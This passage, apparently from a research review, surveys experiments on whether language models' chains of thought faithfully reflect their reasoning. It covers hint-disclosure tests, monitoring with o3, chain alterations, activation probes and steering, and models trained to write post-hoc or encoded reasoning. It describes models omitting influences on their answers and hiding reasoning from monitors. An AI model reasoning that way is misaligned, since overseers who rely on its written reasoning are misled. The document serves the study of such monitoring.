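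The models were almost always faithful by the relaxed standard when they needed a chain of thought to use the clue. Among 21,272 such responses, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with complex clues. So the chain almost always includes the reasoning needed to use a clue, but it may omit where that reasoning came from. This fits the theoretical results on problems too hard for a single pass.

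METR also had OpenAI's o3 read each chain, without the prompt, and classify whether the model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had, including about 99% of those with the easiest clues, and correctly classified 96.2% of the others as not using one. The models used clues on problems they couldn't solve and worked without clues on problems they could, so failed attempts at a solution may have made some cases easier to detect. False alarms would also be a problem in practice, because if a model used a clue in only one response out of 1,000, the detector would wrongly flag about 38 of the other 999.

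Another difficulty is that models often ignore the clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time, and Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested Claude Opus 4. METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have affected how openly the models discussed them. When a model rarely uses a clue, its disclosure rate is based on only a few cases, which may be unusual.

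Developers have since looked at whether models can change their written reasoning when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) describes models' limited ability to do so as reassuring, because it makes misbehavior harder to hide. But The Decoder notes that the chains may still be unreliable, since training that directly rewards how a chain looks could stop it from reflecting the model's actual reasoning.

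## Experiments that alter the reasoning or read the model's internal states

A hint test shows whether a model mentions an influence on its answer, but not whether it used the reasoning it wrote. To test that, researchers change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the model may have reached the answer some other way. Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's activations before it has written anything.

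### Four ways to alter a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four tests that have since become standard. This is how each would apply to the valid solution to the seating puzzle, which puts Ben in seat 1, then Ana in seat 3 and Cleo in seat 2:

| Test | Change to the chain | Result if the model uses the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The chain stops after "So Ben is in seat 1", and the model must answer | The model may get the other seats wrong |
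| Adding a mistake | "Ana is in seat 3" becomes "Ana is in seat 2" | The answer becomes "Ben, Ana, Cleo" |
| Paraphrasing | Different words, same meaning | The answer stays the same, unless the wording carries hidden information |
| Filler text | A row of dots replaces the whole chain | The model does about as well as when it answers directly |

How much models depended on their chains varied a good deal between tasks. With both early answering and added mistakes, they depended on them most on AQuA, the algebra questions, and LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The improvement in accuracy from a chain on a given task poorly predicted how much the model depended on the chain.

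Lanham and colleagues considered two explanations for the differences between tasks. Models may rely on the chain when they can't do a task without it, or the link between the steps and the conclusion may be clearer in logical problems. The evidence favors the first explanation, because models of different sizes gave different results on the same task. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which applies the same four tests to different languages, reports that faithfulness is higher in languages with less training data. This also fits the first explanation, since models are presumably weaker in those languages.

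### The last line of the chain

Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the end of such a solution also changes the stated answer, so a model that merely copies the last line will seem to depend on the reasoning.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured the size of this effect. Small open models received GSM8K problems together with worked solutions and had to give the answer. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last third of each solution by changing numbers and swapping operations, then repeated the test with the answer line removed. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters:

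| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

With the answer line included, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the model's score by 76 points, while corrupting the rest did not lower it. Without the line, corrupting the last third lowered the score by only 4 points. A researcher who tested only the original solutions might have concluded that the important reasoning happens at the end.

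Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. With a correct answer line, the model scored 100% when the reasoning was correct and 95% when it was wrong. With a wrong answer line, it scored 40% when the reasoning was correct and 2% when it was wrong. Garcia emphasizes how much more the answer line mattered, but correct reasoning still raised the score by 38 percentage points when the answer line was wrong.

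The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer on 59% of problems when it was the last step of the solution, but on only 2% when it was in a header above the question.

Larger models were harder to mislead. On the same version of the test, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong answer 59% of the time with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model followed it 100% of the time on a more strongly worded version, so comparing that figure with the larger models' rates above would exaggerate the effect of size.

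The reasoning steps matter even without the line that states the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B got only 6% of the problems right from the question alone. When Garcia had it write its own solutions and interrupted it to ask for the answer, its accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% when it finished. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step, so it was clearly not justifying answers it already had.

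Early steps can also matter more than later ones. In 60 problems whose solutions never restate the answer, the first third of each solution sets out the quantities needed later. Corrupting that third cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%.

Edits can have side effects unrelated to reasoning. In one version, Garcia replaced the answer line with text that included "Let me verify this computation", and Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect. Similarly, Zaman and Srivastava replaced a chain with one set of three dots instead of a long row because they had found repeated filler less reliable.

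### What recovery from a mistake means

One way to avoid the problem of the answer line is to stop the solution partway and let the model finish it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) did this with 13 models ranging from 3 billion to 685 billion parameters, using 100 GSM8K problems for each of five kinds of change.

In one problem, Mona joins nine groups in an online game and plays with four other people in each. The correct solution begins with 9 × 4 = 36, but the altered one ends after 9 × 4 = 15. Wrong results like this reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60%, while large models' accuracy fell much less.

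The other changes did less damage. Small models lost about 10% when the solution skipped steps, or when it included a false equation attributed to the problem's author. Models lost at most 6% when the solution included irrelevant remarks. This may understate the effect, because the padded solution in Aravindan and Kejriwal's example still contains the final answer, which a model could copy.

Even medium-sized models lost more than 5% when the units were changed. One problem asks how many hours Larry jogs in total if he jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days. The altered solution correctly gives his time as 14,400 seconds, so the model only has to identify the unit and convert the time to 4 hours. Of the five changes, this is the best test of whether the model keeps track of what the numbers mean.

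A good score on these tests is harder to interpret, because a model can reach the right answer either by reading the chain carefully or by ignoring it. Suppose a model is given a chain containing 9 × 4 = 15 and still gets Mona's problem right. It may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, or it may have solved the problem from the question alone.

Sometimes the text shows how the model recovered, because the model writes that 9 × 4 is really 36. Otherwise, the best check is Garcia's question-only condition, which tests whether the model can answer without a chain. If it can, its recovery shows very little about whether it used one. If it can't, it must have got something from the correct part of the solution or from the new steps it wrote.

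This also means total dependence on the chain isn't a sensible goal. A model that accepted every mistake in its own reasoning would get a perfect score on a test for dependence, but nobody would want to use it.

### Text without relevant content

A row of dots didn't help the models in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but those models had no training in using dots. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to replace their reasoning steps with meaningless dots without losing performance.

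Liu and colleagues tried something similar with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They used three tasks: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, had scored 15% to 18% on these tasks without a chain of thought and over 92% with one. The researchers trained OLMo on 5,000 examples per task in which the answer was correct but the reasoning came from a different task. For instance, a question about a string of ones and zeros came with a date calculation.

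The training partly worked. In a published example, the model writes about an unrelated problem and still gives the right answer. But Liu and colleagues found it hard to teach this behavior without losing accuracy, which suggests that relevant steps help the model even when it can answer correctly without them.

These experiments show that the visible text doesn't have to contain the reasoning. They are weak evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers trained for this behavior on a few narrow tasks. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated it only in heavily retrained models. Most developers have no reason to train a model on irrelevant reasoning, but a reward that depends only on the final answer wouldn't penalize the behavior if it developed without such training.

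### Finding the answer before the chain begins

Changing the reasoning text gives only indirect evidence about what happens inside a model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to look for the answer in a model's activations at the last token before the chain begins, the colon after "Let's think step by step".

They tested five versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions. To build a probe, they took the average activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

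w = average("yes") − average("no")

This difference, w, is a direction in activation space. The more closely a new question's activations align with w, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes".

The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also altered the chains for 50 correct answers per model and task. These are the ranges across the five models:

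| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed when dots replaced the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Ordering puzzles | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on the ordering puzzles, which resemble the one about Ana, Ben and Cleo. A chain of thought helped most on these puzzles, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. On average, it made little difference to accuracy on anachronisms and social behavior, where the probes were almost perfect. We would expect this if models answer easy questions immediately and work out harder ones as they write.

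The results for anachronisms also show that an early answer can still change. Removing the chain rarely changed the answer, but a misleading chain changed it more than half the time. The misleading chains didn't state an answer, so the models couldn't have copied one.

A probe can accurately predict a model's answer before the model's internal states have determined it. If a sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, those states may first represent that something is impossible, and a probe could predict the answer from that alone. Cox and colleagues accept that their probes probably detect general concepts such as this one.

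#### Steering the answer

To find out whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. At every token, they added a multiple of w:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". On every task, these pushes changed the answers of all five models more often than equally large pushes in a random direction. Strong random pushes also changed many answers, up to about half, which is the rate expected from guessing.

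The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have worked partly by making one answer more likely at that point, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. Stopping the push before the final answer would better test whether an early commitment carries through the reasoning.

Sometimes the steered model invented facts to support its new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One model worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that the sports car was the newest of the three.

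Researchers steered a model towards the wrong answer to a puzzle about golfers. The model wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada had finished first. The misreading helped to justify the answer the model had been steered towards, but anyone who read only the chain would assume that the misreading caused the answer. Some misreadings in ordinary chains could arise in the same way, although this experiment can't show how many.

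Most of the steered reasoning was less tidy than these examples. GPT-5-mini classified the chains, and Cox and colleagues randomly selected 200 of its classifications to check for consistency. In 54% of the sample, the chain contained a false statement and the conclusion didn't follow. Another 23.5% had false statements that supported the conclusion, and in 20% the statements were true but didn't support it. GPT-5-mini labeled the remaining 2.5% as sound, which must be wrong because all the answers were incorrect. When it classified the same chains again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

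The method worked much less well on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model in the study. Probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do more of their reasoning in the written chain of thought. That's plausible given how developers train these models, but the steering method may just be poorly suited to them.

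### What a model computes and what it describes

A model can explain its answer with a valid method that it didn't actually use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

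Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people and learned to add separately, through training on the answers. There is no reason for its explanation to match its method. But Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example is better evidence about explanations given on request than about chains of thought. A model that writes 6 + 9 = 15 and carries the 1 on the page before answering may well use those written digits.

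Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal features behind direct answers with those present after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers treat these features as rough equivalents of concepts.

The experiment used five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question directly and then with a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues found the features that were active at the moment of answering in both cases, removed them from the direct-answer run, and measured the drop in the answer's probability:

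Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features)

Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost none. The amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

The effect also varied by layer, usually peaking in the middle or later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it differed by up to 0.3 between neighboring layers. Some features with a large effect had no counterpart in the written chain of thought.

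Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence of faithfulness, but post-hoc reasoning might also produce one. Suppose a model decides from the concept of a mammal that Fae the cat is a vertebrate, then writes a chain to justify that answer. The concept would be active in both runs, and removing it could well change the direct answer, even though the chain had contributed nothing. The study also used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain, which are the questions where it was least likely to need one.

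### Models trained to reason post hoc

The difficulty with all these measures is that nobody knows how faithful an ordinary model's reasoning really is, so there is nothing to check them against. Liu and colleagues therefore trained models to have known faults and tested whether their measures could detect them. Besides the model that wrote about unrelated tasks, they trained two more versions of OLMo:

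- **Post-hoc.** The prompt gave the correct answer, and the model learned to write plausible reasoning for it.
- **Encoded.** The model learned to write its reasoning in a code, which replaced numbers and important terms with other words.

They then measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed when they removed the chain, paraphrased it or replaced it with irrelevant reasoning. For removal, the score is

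necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) ÷ −(log p₁ + log p₀)

where p₁ is the probability of the answer with the chain and p₀ is the probability without it. A score near 0 means the chain made no difference, and a score near 1 means the answer depended on it.

Each measure detected a different fault. Removing the chain identified the model with post-hoc reasoning, paraphrasing identified the one with encoded reasoning, and substituting irrelevant text identified the one that already wrote irrelevant text. The signal from paraphrasing was strongest early in training and faded later on the grid task, so a developer who tested only the finished model could miss it.

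The post-hoc model was easy to detect because its prompt contained the answer with or without the chain, so removing the chain could hardly change its answer. A model that had reached an answer internally before writing the chain would be harder to detect.

The necessity score can also be misleading. If removing the chain lowers the probability of an answer from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. If it lowers the probability from 99% to 90%, the score is still 0.83, although the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without it. Liu and colleagues compare scores across training, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

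Trying to make post-hoc reasoning look better can make it harder to detect. Developers sometimes create training data by giving a model a question and its answer and having it write the reasoning in between. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning then shared fewer words with the answer, but the answer had more influence on it, as measured by how much more predictable each token became when the model could see the answer.

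Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. They got better results by having the model first write an outline, with entries such as "calculate the ratio" but no values. Models trained on the resulting reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning that merely omitted the answer.

### Why one score for a model is not enough

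Results from the different methods agree most clearly that models depend more on written steps when they can't do a task without them. Lanham and colleagues' results on algebra and logic suggest this, as do Garcia's interrupted solutions and the weaker probes on ordering puzzles. METR used a different method, experiments with difficult clues, and reached much the same conclusion.

The methods can give conflicting results for the same model on the same task. On the ordering puzzles, a chain of thought raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy from 72.4% to 83.2%, and its probe had an AUC of only 0.69, so the model seems to have worked out many answers as it wrote. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with dots, none of the 50 answers they tested changed, which suggests that the model didn't need its reasoning. A misleading chain changed 30% of those answers, which suggests that the model sometimes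 followed the chain.

The disagreement comes partly from how the tests were designed. Cox and colleagues replaced chains with dots only where the model had answered correctly, and they left worked examples of reasoning in the prompt. The tests also measure different properties. A model may follow a misleading chain even when it does not need one. It may also need every step of its chain and still not mention the professor whose opinion it adopted.

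An average over many tasks would also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. A developer could raise a model's score by testing it on harder questions. The score might then fall with the next model because that model could answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning.
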